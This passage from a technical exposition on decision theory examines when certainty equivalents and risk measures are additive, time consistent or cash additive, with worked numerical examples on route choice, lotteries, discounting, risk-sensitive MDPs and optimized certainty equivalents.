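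Suppose the trip continues beyond the junction on a road whose travel time has mean 10 and variance 2 and is independent of the times on both routes. The variances add, so the steady route scores 21 + √3 = 22.73 and the fast route 20 + √7 = 22.65. The driver should now take the fast route, even though the last road must be driven either way, because the extra variance raises the steady route's standard deviation by 0.73 and the fast route's by only 0.41. The choice still reverses if we shift all the times upwards and cut off the infinite tails of their normal distributions.

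When travel times are normally distributed, the entropic score is the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. The last road adds 10 + γ to the score of both routes, so it cannot change their order.

A normalised, cash-additive C is additive for independent payoffs if and only if there are no such reversals. The proof is similar to the one for sure amounts. If an agent remains indifferent between X and the sure amount C(X) when an independent Y is added to both, then C(X + Y) = C(C(X) + Y), which equals C(X) + C(Y) by cash additivity.

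The property also lets a standard shortest-path algorithm find the best route through a network of roads with independent travel times, because the value of a route is then the sum of the values of its roads. If the score includes the standard deviation, part of an optimal route may not be optimal itself, so the algorithm can fail. Cominetti and Torrico do not claim that drivers are consistent in this way. They add that requiring consistency for every bounded travel time may be too strict, since drivers may only ever compare a much narrower set.

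### Why the weighting function must be the identity

A rank-dependent certainty equivalent with a continuous weighting function w is additive for independent payoffs if and only if w(p) = p for all p and the utility function u is linear or exponential.

Independent additivity implies cash additivity, so u must be linear or exponential, and only w remains unknown. Let X and Y be independent payoffs, where X pays z with probability p, Y pays z with probability q, and each pays nothing otherwise. Then X + Y is at least z with probability p + q − pq and equals 2z with probability pq.

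Suppose first that u is exponential, and write s = 1 − exp(−γz). Then

exp(−γC(X)) = 1 − s w(p),

exp(−γC(Y)) = 1 − s w(q),

exp(−γC(X + Y)) = 1 − s w(p + q − pq) − s(1 − s)w(pq).

Independent additivity makes the last expression the product of the other two. This holds for every positive z, and therefore for infinitely many values of s, so the coefficients of s and s² must match. They give a sum rule and a product rule:

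w(p + q − pq) + w(pq) = w(p) + w(q),

w(pq) = w(p)w(q).

Taking logarithms turns the product rule into Cauchy's equation, so w must be a power, w(p) = p^k with k > 0. At p = q = 1/2, the sum rule then requires the average of (3/4)^k and (1/4)^k to be (1/2)^k. This holds only for k = 1, because p^k is strictly convex if k > 1 and strictly concave if k < 1. For example, w(p) = p² satisfies the product rule but not the sum rule, since the average of 9/16 and 1/16 is 5/16, not 1/4.

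Under linear utility, C(X) = z w(p), and the same two payoffs give only the sum rule. Cominetti and Torrico prove that the sum rule is enough. They rewrite it as

w(p + q(1 − p)) − w(p) = w(q) − w(pq).

An increasing function has a derivative at almost every point, so w has a slope d at some p₀ strictly between 0 and 1. When p = p₀, the rewritten equation shows that w(q) − w(p₀q) is approximately d(1 − p₀)q for small q, with an error that is small relative to q. The same approximation holds with p₀q, p₀²q and so on in place of q. When we add all of these, the left-hand sides telescope to w(q) and the right-hand sides sum to dq, so w has slope d at 0. For any other p, dividing the rewritten equation by q(1 − p) and letting q shrink to zero shows that w has slope d immediately to the right of p. A continuous function with the same right-hand slope everywhere is a straight line, and since w(0)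 = 0 and w(1) = 1, w is the identity.

Luan proved the theorem earlier for twice-differentiable functions by differentiating the sum rule with respect to both probabilities. Goovaerts, Kaas and Laeven (2010), in *A note on additive risk measures in rank-dependent utility*, arrive at the same utility and weighting functions for the premium that leaves an insurer's rank-dependent utility unchanged when it accepts a claim. This premium is not always a certainty equivalent.

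The assumption that w is continuous is necessary here. The worst outcome, which is the extreme pessimist's certainty equivalent, is additive for independent payoffs even though its w jumps at p = 1. If each of two independent payoffs can come close to its lower limit, both can do so at once, so the worst outcome of the sum is the sum of the worst outcomes. The best outcome is additive for the same reason. Cominetti and Torrico consider only finite γ, which excludes both of these cases.

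Under linear utility, the certainty equivalent can also be a mixture of these extremes and the mean. For example, let w(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p for 0 < p < 1, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. This function satisfies the sum rule, and the certainty equivalent is 0.1 times the best outcome, plus 0.6 times the mean, plus 0.3 times the worst outcome. The certainty equivalent is 40 for one toss and 80 for two independent tosses.

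### Payoffs that move together

Comonotonic additivity requires C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) when X and Y are comonotonic, meaning that they rise and fall together. Under rank-dependent utility, this requires the utility function u to be linear, as Luan's argument from scale invariance showed, but allows any weighting function w, whereas independent additivity restricts w. Because the same ranking of states applies to X, Y and their sum, all three have the same decision weights, so with linear utility the certainty equivalents add up.

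Two tickets on the same toss are comonotonic. The table compares them with two tickets on independent tosses, again with γ = 0.01.

| Utility | Weighting | Sum of separate values | Independent tosses | Same toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| linear | p² | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| exponential | none | 76.0 | 76.0 | 56.6 |
| exponential | p² | 34.4 | 46.2 | 24.4 |

For continuous w, only the expected value is additive for both independent and comonotonic pairs. Luan also proves that two payoffs can be both independent and comonotonic only if one of them is a sure amount. If two independent payoffs X and Y both vary, X is sometimes high when Y is low and sometimes low when Y is high, which comonotonicity forbids. The two additivity requirements therefore overlap only in cash additivity, where one payoff is a sure amount.

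Comonotonic additivity leads to linear utility even if we don't assume a rank-dependent model. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) shows that if a law-invariant, monotone and normalised rule satisfies Yaari's dual independence for comonotonic payoffs, it must be an expected value under some weighting function.

A risk-averse person might want less than additivity, namely that combining payoffs never destroys value:

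C(X + Y) ≥ C(X) + C(Y) for all X and Y, independent or not.

For insurance premiums, the corresponding inequality is subadditivity, which means that the premium for two claims together is at most the sum of the separate premiums. Luan proves that under rank-dependent utility with risk-averse utility and weighting functions, subadditivity holds only if utility is linear. Setting Y to a sure amount m in C(X + Y) ≥ C(X) + C(Y) gives C(X + m) ≥ C(X) + m. Applying the same inequality to X + m and −m gives C(X) ≥ C(X + m) − m. Together these give C(X + m) = C(X) + m, which is cash additivity, so u is linear or exponential. Exponential utility violates the inequality for two tickets on the same toss, which are worth 56.6 together but a total of 76.0 when valued separately. With linear utility and a convex w, the inequality holds because C is the lowest expected value over a set of models, and the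 lowest value of a sum is at least the sum of the lowest values.

### Every additive rule is an average of entropic values

Without a utility or weighting function in the model, independent additivity allows more rules. Mu and colleagues consider any rule C for bounded payoffs that is normalised, law invariant, monotone and independently additive. They prove that every such rule is an average of entropic certainty equivalents,

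C(X) = the average of C_γ(X) over γ,

where γ ranges from −∞ (the best outcome) to ∞ (the worst), both ends included, and the rule determines the weights in the average uniquely. The converse is easy, since each C_γ is monotone and independently additive and averaging preserves both properties. The mixture of best outcome, mean and worst outcome above is one example.

Another person puts half the weight on γ = 0.01 and half on γ = −0.01. A 1 per cent chance of winning 100 is worth 0.63 at γ = 0.01 and 1.70 at γ = −0.01, so this person values it at 1.17. By symmetry, they would also pay 1.17 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. If each costs 1, they buy both the lottery ticket and the insurance, whatever independent risks they already hold. A person with a single finite γ buys at most one of them or, if γ = 0, is indifferent to both.

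Cominetti and Torrico's conclusion that only entropic rules prevent reversals on the road therefore depends on the theories of choice they considered. Any fixed average across γ also prevents reversals and lets a shortest-path algorithm find the best route.

What rules out the other averages is the independence axiom of expected utility. Mu and colleagues show that an average satisfies it only if all the weight is on one γ. They also study a weaker axiom, betweenness, under which a person who is indifferent between two payoffs is also indifferent between either of them and any lottery over the two. It leaves only the rules

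C(X) = β C_aβ(X) + (1 − β) C_−a(1−β)(X),

with β between 0 and 1 and a ≥ 0, where the subscripts are the values of γ. The person who gambles and insures has β = 1/2 and a = 0.02. For them, X is worth c exactly when

E[exp(X/100)] = exp(c/50) × E[exp(−X/100)].

If two payoffs satisfy this equation, so does any lottery between them, because both expectations are averages over the distribution.

An additive rule values every payoff at or below its mean if and only if all its weight is on γ ≥ 0. A mean-preserving spread then never raises the value the rule assigns, because it never raises the value assigned by any of the rule's components. Under rank-dependent utility, this condition on spreads was stronger than requiring that no payoff be valued above its mean, but for independently additive rules the two are equivalent. The negative of a rule with all its weight on γ ≥ 0 is a convex risk measure,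 because it is an average of convex functions. Independent additivity and a preference for diversification therefore do not single out one entropic risk measure.

### How noise reveals the ranking

The core of the proof is a way of comparing two payoffs that first-order dominance leaves unranked. Suppose that X pays 100 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, while Y is equally likely to be any amount from −60 to 40. Neither dominates the other, because Y has the higher chance of exceeding 0 (0.4 against 1/3) and X has the higher chance of exceeding 40. Now add to each an independent Z that is 20 or −20 with equal chances. The chance of exceeding −20 is then 2/3 for X + Z and 0.6 for Y + Z, and the chance of exceeding 20 is 1/3 against 0.2. In fact X + Z dominates Y + Z at every level. A monotone, independently additive rule must therefore satisfy

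C(X) + C(Z) = C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z) = C(Y) + C(Z),

and so C(X) ≥ C(Y).

Mu and colleagues prove that a suitable bounded Z exists whenever C_γ(X) > C_γ(Y) for every γ, including the infinite ones. Their Z is a normal variable with a very large variance V and its far tails removed. Before the removal, P(X + Z > y) − P(Y + Z > y) is a positive number times

∫ [P(X > x) − P(Y > x)] exp(xy/V) exp(−x²/2V) dx.

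Since X and Y are bounded, the last factor is nearly 1 for all relevant x when V is large. Without it, the integral equals

(E[exp(aX)] − E[exp(aY)])/a, with a = y/V,

or the difference in means if a = 0. This is positive because C_γ(X) exceeds C_γ(Y) at γ = −a. Each level y thus corresponds to one value of γ, so X + Z dominates Y + Z if X has the higher entropic value for every γ. If some of the inequalities are only weak, one can add a small sure amount to X and then let it shrink to zero.

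C(X) therefore depends on X only through the curve γ ↦ C_γ(X). Adding independent payoffs adds their curves, and raising a curve cannot lower C. C extends to a monotone linear functional on all continuous curves. By the Riesz representation theorem, such a functional is an integral with nonnegative weights, and normalisation makes the weights sum to 1.

Actuaries had found the same family earlier under a stronger assumption. Goovaerts, Kaas, Laeven and Qihe Tang called it the mixed exponential premium in *A Comonotonic Image of Independence for Additive Risk Measures* (2004). According to Mu and colleagues, the 2004 axioms directly required that a payoff with a higher entropic value for every γ receive a higher value. The argument with noise shows that this requirement follows from ordinary monotonicity, which answers a question the 2004 paper left open.

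### Larger domains and weaker requirements

The set of additive rules depends on which payoffs the rules must cover. If the domain includes every payoff whose entropic values are all finite, such as normal payoffs, the weights must lie within a finite range of γ. A normal payoff is then worth μ − γ̄σ²/2, where γ̄ is the weighted average of γ, so choices among normal payoffs can be used to infer only that average. If the domain includes every payoff with finite moments, the expected value is the only additive rule left because some of these payoffs have thick tails, as three of the four authors had shown in earlier work.

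*Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) replaces monotonicity with aversion to mean-preserving spreads, for payoffs with a finite p-th moment. If p is finite and at least 2, the independently additive certainty equivalents are the mean minus a nonnegative multiple of the variance. These can violate monotonicity, as in the toss example. If p is below 2, the mean is the only independently additive certainty equivalent.

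Keeping monotonicity but weakening additivity gives a larger family. Mu and colleagues prove that C(X) is then the lowest of a set of averages across γ, provided that combining independent payoffs never lowers their total value and that two independent payoffs with the same distribution are together worth exactly twice as much as one. The second condition is necessary because, without it, the logarithm of the average of exp(best outcome) and exp(worst outcome) would also qualify, although it is not the lowest of any such set.

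*Meyer risk measures* (2025) calls independent additivity "a strong and highly restrictive assumption". One argument for it concerns organisations that delegate decisions. Suppose one employee has exponential utility with γ = 0.01 and chooses a sure 40 over a coin toss that pays 100 or 0. A colleague who maximises expected value chooses an independent toss with the same payoffs over a sure 48. Their employer ends up with 40 plus a toss. If both had chosen the other option, it would have had 48 plus a toss, which is 8 higher at every quantile.

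Mu and colleagues prove that when employees choose separately among independent gambles, their combined choices are never dominated if and only if they all use the same independently additive rule. The proof assumes a continuity condition and a preference for more money. The result also applies to one person who makes several decisions separately. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker had already shown that such a person can choose a dominated combination if adding a sure amount to both options can reverse a choice. Cash additivity prevents that reversal, but independent additivity is needed to rule out all dominated combinations.

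### Payoffs with several components

*Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* extends the theorem to payoffs that are lists of amounts, such as the incomes of several groups. The certainty equivalent is still one number, for example the sure payment, equal for every group, that is as good as the risky policy. Every law-invariant, monotone and independently additive certainty equivalent is an average of terms, each with a γ and a set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each term is the entropic value of the random total obtained by applying the weights to the components in each state. When the components are the incomes of groups, the weights are welfare weights. The proof follows the same two steps, using a theorem by the mathematician Tobias Fritz to supply the noise.

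Suppose that a policy gives 100 to one of two groups, chosen by a coin toss, and nothing to the other. One planner first averages the two groups' amounts in each state. The average is 50 in both states, so the policy is as good as a sure 50 for each group, whatever γ is. Another planner computes the entropic value for each group separately, with γ = 0.01, and then averages the two values. Each group faces a coin toss between 100 and 0, which is worth 38.0, so the policy is also worth 38.0. Both planners value any sure allocation at the average of the two amounts, so choices among sure allocations cannot distinguish them. Even choices among risky policies may not determine the weights on the terms. At γ = 0, for instance, the value depends on the welfare weights only through their average.

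## Can the certainty equivalent be computed one stage at a time?

Suppose a ticket pays 100 unless two fair coin flips both fail. We can value it in one step, as a 3/4 chance of 100 and a 1/4 chance of nothing. We can also work backwards, first finding the certainty equivalent of the 1/2 chance of 100 that remains if the first flip fails, then valuing equal chances of 100 and that amount.

Under exponential utility with γ = 0.01, the single evaluation gives 64.3. Evaluated in stages, the toss is worth 38.0, and equal chances of 100 or 38.0 are again worth 64.3. With the weighting function w(p) = p², the two methods give different values. The single evaluation gives 43.9, but in stages the toss is worth 17.2, and equal chances of 100 or 17.2 are worth 32.4.

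A certainty equivalent passes the stage test if replacing each later lottery by its certainty equivalent never changes the value of the whole. Let C(X | t) be the certainty equivalent of X given everything known at time t. Seen from the start, it is itself a random payoff, because it depends on what happens before t. The stage test requires

C(X) = C(C(X | t)) for every X and t,

which risk theorists call time consistency. Independent additivity concerns later payoffs that have nothing to do with earlier events. The stage test also covers cases like this ticket, where the second flip matters only if the first fails.

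### Why expected utility passes

Suppose that the first stage leads to lottery Yᵢ with probability pᵢ. The certainty equivalent of Yᵢ has utility E[u(Yᵢ)], by definition. A payoff that gives C(Yᵢ) with probability pᵢ therefore has expected utility

p₁E[u(Y₁)] + … + pₙE[u(Yₙ)],

which is the expected utility of the whole. Applying u⁻¹ gives the same certainty equivalent both ways.

The proof works for every continuous, strictly increasing u, so passing the stage test does not require cash additivity. Under logarithmic utility, a ticket that pays 100 if two coin flips both fail and 200 otherwise is worth 168.2 when evaluated all at once. In stages, if the first flip fails, the second gives equal chances of 100 or 200, which is worth 141.4. The whole ticket then gives equal chances of 200 or 141.4, which is worth √(200 × 141.4) = 168.2.

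### Why probability weighting fails

A rank-dependent certainty equivalent with a continuous weighting function passes the stage test only if w(p) = p, whatever the utility function. To see why, suppose two independent events with probabilities p and q resolve one after the other, and a ticket pays either H or a smaller amount L.

If the ticket pays H only when both events happen, a single evaluation gives H the weight w(pq), while evaluation by stages gives it w(p)w(q). If one event is enough, the two weights are w(p + q − pq) and w(p) + (1 − w(p))w(q). The stage test therefore requires

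w(pq) = w(p)w(q) and w(p + q − pq) + w(pq) = w(p) + w(q).

Independent additivity led to the same two rules under exponential utility, and only w(p) = p satisfies both. Using a different weighting function at each stage does not change this result, because setting p or q to 1 in the product rule shows that each stage's function must equal the one used for the whole.

The function w(p) = p² satisfies the product rule, so a ticket that needs both flips to succeed has the same value in a single evaluation and by stages. For the ticket that needs only one success, the prize has a weight of 9/16 in a single evaluation but 7/16 by stages. The gap widens as the number of stages grows. If ten equally likely chances to win replace the two flips, with the overall probability of winning still 3/4, the value by stages falls to 10.3. With a hundred chances it falls to 1.2, because each chance is so small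 that its square is negligible.

Some discontinuous weighting functions give the same value whether a gamble is evaluated by stages or all at once. One example is the function that values a gamble at its worst outcome, because taking the worst outcome at each stage leads to the worst outcome overall. Most quantiles give different values. If w jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6, the two-flip ticket is worth 100 when evaluated all at once, because its chance of winning is 3/4. Evaluated by stages, it is worth 0, because each result of a flip has probability 1/2, which is below 0.6.

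Delbaen (2019), in *Commonotonicity and Time Consistency for Lebesgue Continuous Monetary Utility Functions*, finds a similar conflict without assuming law invariance. The result applies to rules that are coherent, additive over comonotonic payoffs and satisfy some continuity conditions. Linear utility with a suitable convex weighting function gives such a rule. If the rule is also time consistent, it must value every payoff settled at the first stage at its expected value under one fixed distribution.

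### Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, ask which rules can pass the stage test, without assuming any theory of choice. They assume that each date brings new, independent randomness, rich enough to produce any distribution. The rule must be normalised, monotone, law invariant and cash additive, even for amounts that become known only at time t. It must also be "relevant", which means that a payoff that is never positive and has some chance of a loss of fixed size has a negative value.

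Under these assumptions, the rule is time consistent if and only if

C(X | t) = −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γX) | t]

for one value of γ that is the same at every date. The limits γ = 0, the mean, and γ = ∞, the worst outcome, are included. Relevance excludes the best outcome, which ignores every loss that is not certain. Negative values of γ remain possible unless −C must be a convex risk measure.

The theorem therefore excludes the averages across γ that independent additivity allowed. For example, the person who puts half the weight on γ = 0.01 and half on γ = −0.01 values the two-flip ticket at 73.5 when evaluating it all at once. In stages, they value the second flip at 50, which leaves equal chances of 100 or 50, and they value those at 75.

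When Kupper and Schachermayer drop cash additivity, they obtain every certainty equivalent under expected utility. For this result, they assume that the rule is continuous and strictly monotone, and that a small gamble with a sufficiently poor chance of winning is worse than not gambling. They report that Gerber had earlier proved a related result for insurance premiums that pass the test however one divides the information into stages.

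*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives a shorter proof of the cash-additive theorem and shows that two periods are enough.

Their proof begins with a payoff Y that is independent of everything before time 1. Its value at time 1 must be a fixed number. Otherwise, it would be at least b on some event A and at most a on an equally likely event B, with a < b. A contract that pays Y − b if A happens and nothing otherwise has the same distribution as one that pays Y − b if B happens and nothing otherwise, so law invariance requires the two to have the same value at the start. But at time 1 the contract on A is worth at least 0, while the contract on B is worth at most a − b if B happens and 0 otherwise. Monotonicity then gives the contract on A a value of at least 0 at the start, and relevance gives the contract on B a negative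 value, which is a contradiction.

So the value of a later lottery does not depend on how one reached it, and one can replace it by its certainty equivalent in any compound lottery. A utility function follows from this. Fix two amounts L < H. For x between them, let u(x) be the chance of winning H, instead of L, that makes the gamble worth exactly x. Now replace each outcome xᵢ of a payoff X by the gamble worth xᵢ. The stage test implies that the value does not change. The result is a single gamble that pays H with probability p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), so

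u(C(X)) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is expected utility, and cash additivity makes u linear or exponential. The construction works only if the value of the gamble rises continuously and strictly with the chance of winning. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that it does, except when C always equals the worst outcome.

Kupper and Schachermayer's own proof uses a random walk. Each step is an equally likely gain or loss of a tiny amount ε, plus a sure compensation that makes the step worth exactly 0. By time consistency, the walk is then worth its starting point under any stopping rule. With a suitable stopping rule, its final position approximates almost any given payoff. For instance, with γ = 0.01 and steps of 1, the compensation is 0.005 per step. A walk that starts at 64.3 and stops near 0 or 100 ends near 100 with probability about 3/4, like the two-flip ticket. The compensation for one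 tiny coin toss thus determines the value of every payoff, and as ε shrinks, that compensation determines γ.

### What a rank-dependent person can do

Suppose the holder of the two-flip ticket uses w(p) = p² and γ = 0.01, and knows that if the first flip fails, someone will offer 20 for the ticket. Before the first flip, keeping the ticket to the end is worth 43.9, while planning to accept the offer is worth 34.8, because it gives equal chances of 100 and 20. The holder therefore plans to refuse. If the first flip then fails, the ticket becomes an ordinary toss worth 17.2, so the holder now prefers to accept the 20.

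The holder could commit to the original plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends a version of this in which risks already borne continue to affect preferences. After the failed flip, the holder would still take into account the 100 they could have won, and would sell for no less than 30.6. This preserves both law invariance and the plan. It gives up consequentialism, the principle that choices should depend only on what can still happen, since someone given the same toss without the earlier flip would sell it for 18.

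The holder can instead evaluate by stages from the outset. The ticket is then worth 32.4 before the first flip, the holder plans to accept 20, and that plan does not change. Cash additivity still holds overall because it holds at each stage, but law invariance fails for the ticket as a whole. A single draw with the same 3/4 chance of winning 100 is still worth 43.9, so the holder would pay more than 11 to learn the results of both flips together rather than one at a time.

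Beiglböck and colleagues show that such a person can keep a weaker form of law invariance, which requires two payoffs to have the same value when they have the same distribution and reveal information in the same way over time. Under relevance and a continuity condition, the time-consistent rules with this property are exactly those that apply a law-invariant, cash-additive rule at each stage. The rule can differ between stages, so a toss settled early can have a different value from an identical toss settled late. If the rule is the same at every stage, postponing a toss does not change its value, but splitting it into several smaller chances can.

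*Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* adds the requirement that someone who has committed to a family of models, such as rank-dependent utility, use that family throughout. It gives conditions under which this requirement is compatible with both consequentialism and keeping to one's plans.

Finally, the holder could accept that plans change. A naive holder expects to keep the ticket but sells it after the failed flip, ending up with the plan worth 34.8. A sophisticated holder foresees the sale and values the ticket at 34.8 from the start. By cash additivity, this holder would pay up to 9.1 beforehand to prevent the offer.

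In an experiment by the economists Hey and Panaccione, subjects allocated a sum of money in two successive decisions, with a chance event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. Keeping to a plan for two decisions in a laboratory is probably easier than doing so for years, so the experiment is limited evidence that people could rely on commitment in longer problems.

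### Working backwards through a decision problem

A plan must specify an action for every situation that might arise. With 20 possible situations and two actions in each, there are over a million plans. If the criterion passes the stage test, one can start with the last decisions, replace each by the value of its better action, and work back to the start. This takes 20 comparisons. If the criterion fails the test, working backwards may not produce the best plan as judged at the start. For example, the rank-dependent ticket holder who works backwards sells for 20, although keeping the ticket is worth 9.1 more in a single evaluation.

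The house-selling problem of Bäuerle and Rieder illustrates the method. The owner computes a reservation level for each date and accepts the first offer that reaches it. Suppose each offer is 200 or 300 with equal chances, waiting for another costs 10, and the owner must accept the last one. With γ = 0.01, the certainty equivalent of the last offer is 238.0, so an owner who can wait for one more offer has a reservation level of 238.0 − 10 = 228.0. With two more offers to come, the owner will accept the next one if it is 300 and refuse it if it is 200, since waiting is then worth 228.0. The certainty equivalent of an equal chance of 300 or 228.0 is 257.6, so the reservation level is 257.6 − 10 = 247.6.

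For a risk-neutral owner the two levels are 240 and 260. Bäuerle and Rieder prove in general that a more risk-averse decision maker never stops later than a less risk-averse one. Logarithmic utility also passes the stage test, but the owner would have to recompute the levels for each amount of upkeep already paid.

### Discounting

The entropic measure does not scale in proportion to the stake, so discounting the certainty equivalent gives a different result from taking the certainty equivalent of the discounted payoff. Let d be the discount factor, so that one unit of money next year is worth d today. With d = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the results for a toss for 100 are as follows.

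| Toss and payment | Discounted certainty equivalent | Certainty equivalent of the discounted payoff |
|---|---|---|
| after 1 year | 34.2 | 35.2 |
| after 20 years | 4.6 | 5.9 |

Discounting the payoff first shrinks the stake, which has the same effect as lowering risk aversion. For money 20 years away, the effective γ falls from 0.01 to 0.0012, so the person is nearly risk neutral.

This can lead to a change of plan. Suppose that in 20 years the person can choose between the toss and a sure 45. Today the sure amount is worth 5.5, less than the toss, so they plan to take the toss. If they apply γ = 0.01 afresh then, the toss is worth 38.0 and they take the 45.

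One remedy is to keep risk aversion constant in today's money, so that the person still uses 0.0012 in year 20 and chooses the toss as planned. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies entropic measures whose risk aversion can change over time and shows that they are time consistent when risk aversion is constant. If risk aversion can fall but not rise, they are consistent in a weaker sense, in that a person who is certain to reject a position tomorrow also rejects it today.

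The other remedy is to work recursively, at each date taking the entropic certainty equivalent of next year's value with γ = 0.01 and then discounting it. This also prevents changes of plan, but the value now depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. The coin toss that pays in year 20 is worth 5.9 if it takes place during the first year and 4.6 if it takes place in year 20. Risk aversion measured in today's money grows from year to year, so the recursive value is not the entropic value of the discounted total.

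Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study the recursive method in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from data. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the best achievable value V satisfies

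V(s) = the maximum over a of { r(s, a) + d × C(V(next state)) }.

This Bellman equation can be solved by starting with V = 0 and repeatedly substituting the current estimate into the right-hand side. The estimates converge because C is monotone and cash additive. If two estimates of V differ by at most e in every state, their certainty equivalents also differ by at most e, and discounting reduces the difference to at most de. With rewards between 0 and 1 and d = 0.9, 66 rounds bring the estimate within 0.01 of the solution. The same argument covers exponential utility with probability weighting, as long as one applies that certainty equivalent recursively.

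Learning is much harder when the program must estimate the transition probabilities from a simulator. Mortensen and Talebi prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with |γ|/(1 − d), for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents. With γ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 multiplies the exponential factor in their lower bound by about 22,000, while the corresponding bound for a risk-neutral agent grows only eightfold. The difference arises because exponential utility gives a state worth 10 less than the others about 22,000 times as much weight in the expectation, and a small sample can easily miss a rare transition to that state.

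Mortensen and Talebi treat the choice between the recursive criterion and a single evaluation of the discounted total as a modelling decision. A single evaluation is often easier to interpret, but it may let the agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control. The recursive criterion discourages entering such states at every step, which may be too cautious for some applications.

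## Can other utility functions be made cash additive by a different definition?

Under expected utility, the certainty equivalent u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) is cash additive only if u is linear or exponential. Actuaries and optimisation theorists use two other ways of turning a utility function into a sure amount, and both are cash additive for a much wider range of utility functions. The three amounts can be very different. Let u(x) = 0.5x for gains and 2x for losses, so a loss counts four times as much as an equal gain.

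| Definition | 100 or 0 | 50 or −50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary certainty equivalent | 50 | −18.75 | −68.75 |
| zero-utility value | 20 | −30 | −50 |
| optimized certainty equivalent | 25 | −25 | −50 |

The ordinary certainty equivalent of the toss for 100 or 0 is its mean, because u is linear over gains. Subtracting 50 from both outcomes turns the 0 into a loss of 50, and the certainty equivalent falls by 68.75 instead of 50.

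### The price that leaves utility unchanged

The zero-utility value Z(X) is the amount z that solves

E[u(X − z)] = u(0).

It is the highest price a person could pay for X without being worse off than with nothing. Someone who pays z for the toss ends up with a gain of 100 − z or a loss of z. With the utility function above, the utilities of the gain and the loss cancel when 0.25(100 − z) = z, so z = 20.

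If u is continuous and strictly increasing, a bounded payoff X has exactly one zero-utility value, the z at which E[u(X − z)] = u(0). This is because E[u(X − z)] falls continuously as z rises, from at least u(0) when z is the lower limit of X to at most u(0) when z is the upper limit. Like Gerber's insurance premium, the zero-utility value is cash additive because adding m to both X and z leaves X − z unchanged.

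This definition gives a buying price, whereas the ordinary certainty equivalent is a selling price. For a ticket paying 100 on heads, with logarithmic utility and other wealth of 100, the buying price was 38.2 and the selling price was 41.4. Adding 50 to both outcomes raises the buying price by exactly 50, to 88.2, because a buyer who pays 50 more for 50 more has the same final wealth as before in each state. It raises the selling price by 52.2, to 93.6, because the seller compares two positions that are both 50 richer than before.

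In Tsanakas and Desli's version of the insurance equation, an insurer with initial surplus s charges the premium that makes the expected utility of s − claim + premium equal to u(s). With s = 0, this is the principle of zero utility, which they credit to Hans Bühlmann's 1970 book. The equation rarely has an explicit solution, but it does for quadratic utility. For u(x) = x − x²/1000, it gives

Z(X) = E[X] − (500 − √(250,000 − Var[X])),

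provided that X − Z(X) stays below 500, where u stops increasing. The deduction for the toss is 2.5, whether it pays 100 or 0, 100 or 200, or 200 or 300. Under the ordinary certainty equivalent, the deduction grew from 3.6 for the toss for 100 or 200 to 5.0 for the toss for 200 or 300.

In finance, −Z(X) appears as a capital requirement. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, define the shortfall risk measure as the smallest amount of capital that makes the expected value of a loss function zero or less. If the loss function is ℓ(l) = −u(−l), with u(0) = 0, this amount is −Z(X).

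When u is concave, −Z is a convex risk measure. Let X and Y have zero-utility values y₁ and y₂. By concavity, the expected utility of λX + (1 − λ)Y − (λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂) is at least λE[u(X − y₁)] + (1 − λ)E[u(Y − y₂)], which equals u(0). The mixture's zero-utility value is therefore at least λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

### Taking part of the payoff in advance

Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced the optimized certainty equivalent in 1986, and Ben-Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, showed that its negative gives a wide family of convex risk measures. It is

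O(X) = the maximum over m of { m + E[u(X − m)] },

or the least upper bound if no m attains a maximum. Imagine someone who will receive X tomorrow and can spend m of it today. Money spent today counts at face value, and u applies to whatever remains. For the toss for 100 or 0, the sum in brackets is 25 − 0.25m when m is between 0 and 100, and 25 + 0.5m when m is negative. The best choice is m = 0, which gives 25. For the toss for 50 or −50, the best choice is m = −50. The person sets aside 50 today so that no loss remains tomorrow, and the total is −50 + 25 = −25.

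Adding k to the payoff and spending k more today leaves the remainder unchanged, so every total attainable before is now attainable with k added. Therefore, O(X + k) = O(X) + k.

The maximum must also be finite, and a sure amount c should have value c. Both follow if u(0) = 0 and u(x) ≤ x for every x, because m + E[u(X − m)] is then at most E[X], and when X = c, choosing m = c gives c. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, state the condition for a concave u as a slope of at most 1 just above 0 and at least 1 just below 0.

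The optimized certainty equivalent therefore depends on the scale of u, unlike the ordinary certainty equivalent and the zero-utility value. Doubling the utility function in the example makes its slopes 1 and 4, and the toss for 100 or 0 is then worth 50. Tripling it makes the slopes 1.5 and 6. Each unit set aside today then adds at least 1.5 units of utility tomorrow, so the total has no upper limit.

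When u(0) = 0, the optimized certainty equivalent is at least the zero-utility value Z(X), because choosing m = Z(X) gives a total of Z(X) + 0.

It also has a dual formula like that of the entropic risk measure. For each t ≥ 0, let φ(t) be the largest value of u(x) − tx over all x, so that u(x) ≤ tx + φ(t). Take any distribution Q, and in each state let t be the ratio q/p of its probability under Q to its probability under the reference distribution P. Averaging over P gives

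m + E[u(X − m)] ≤ E_Q[X] + E[φ(q/p)],

because m cancels on the right. For a suitable Q and m the two sides are equal, or can come arbitrarily close, when u is concave and increasing. The result is

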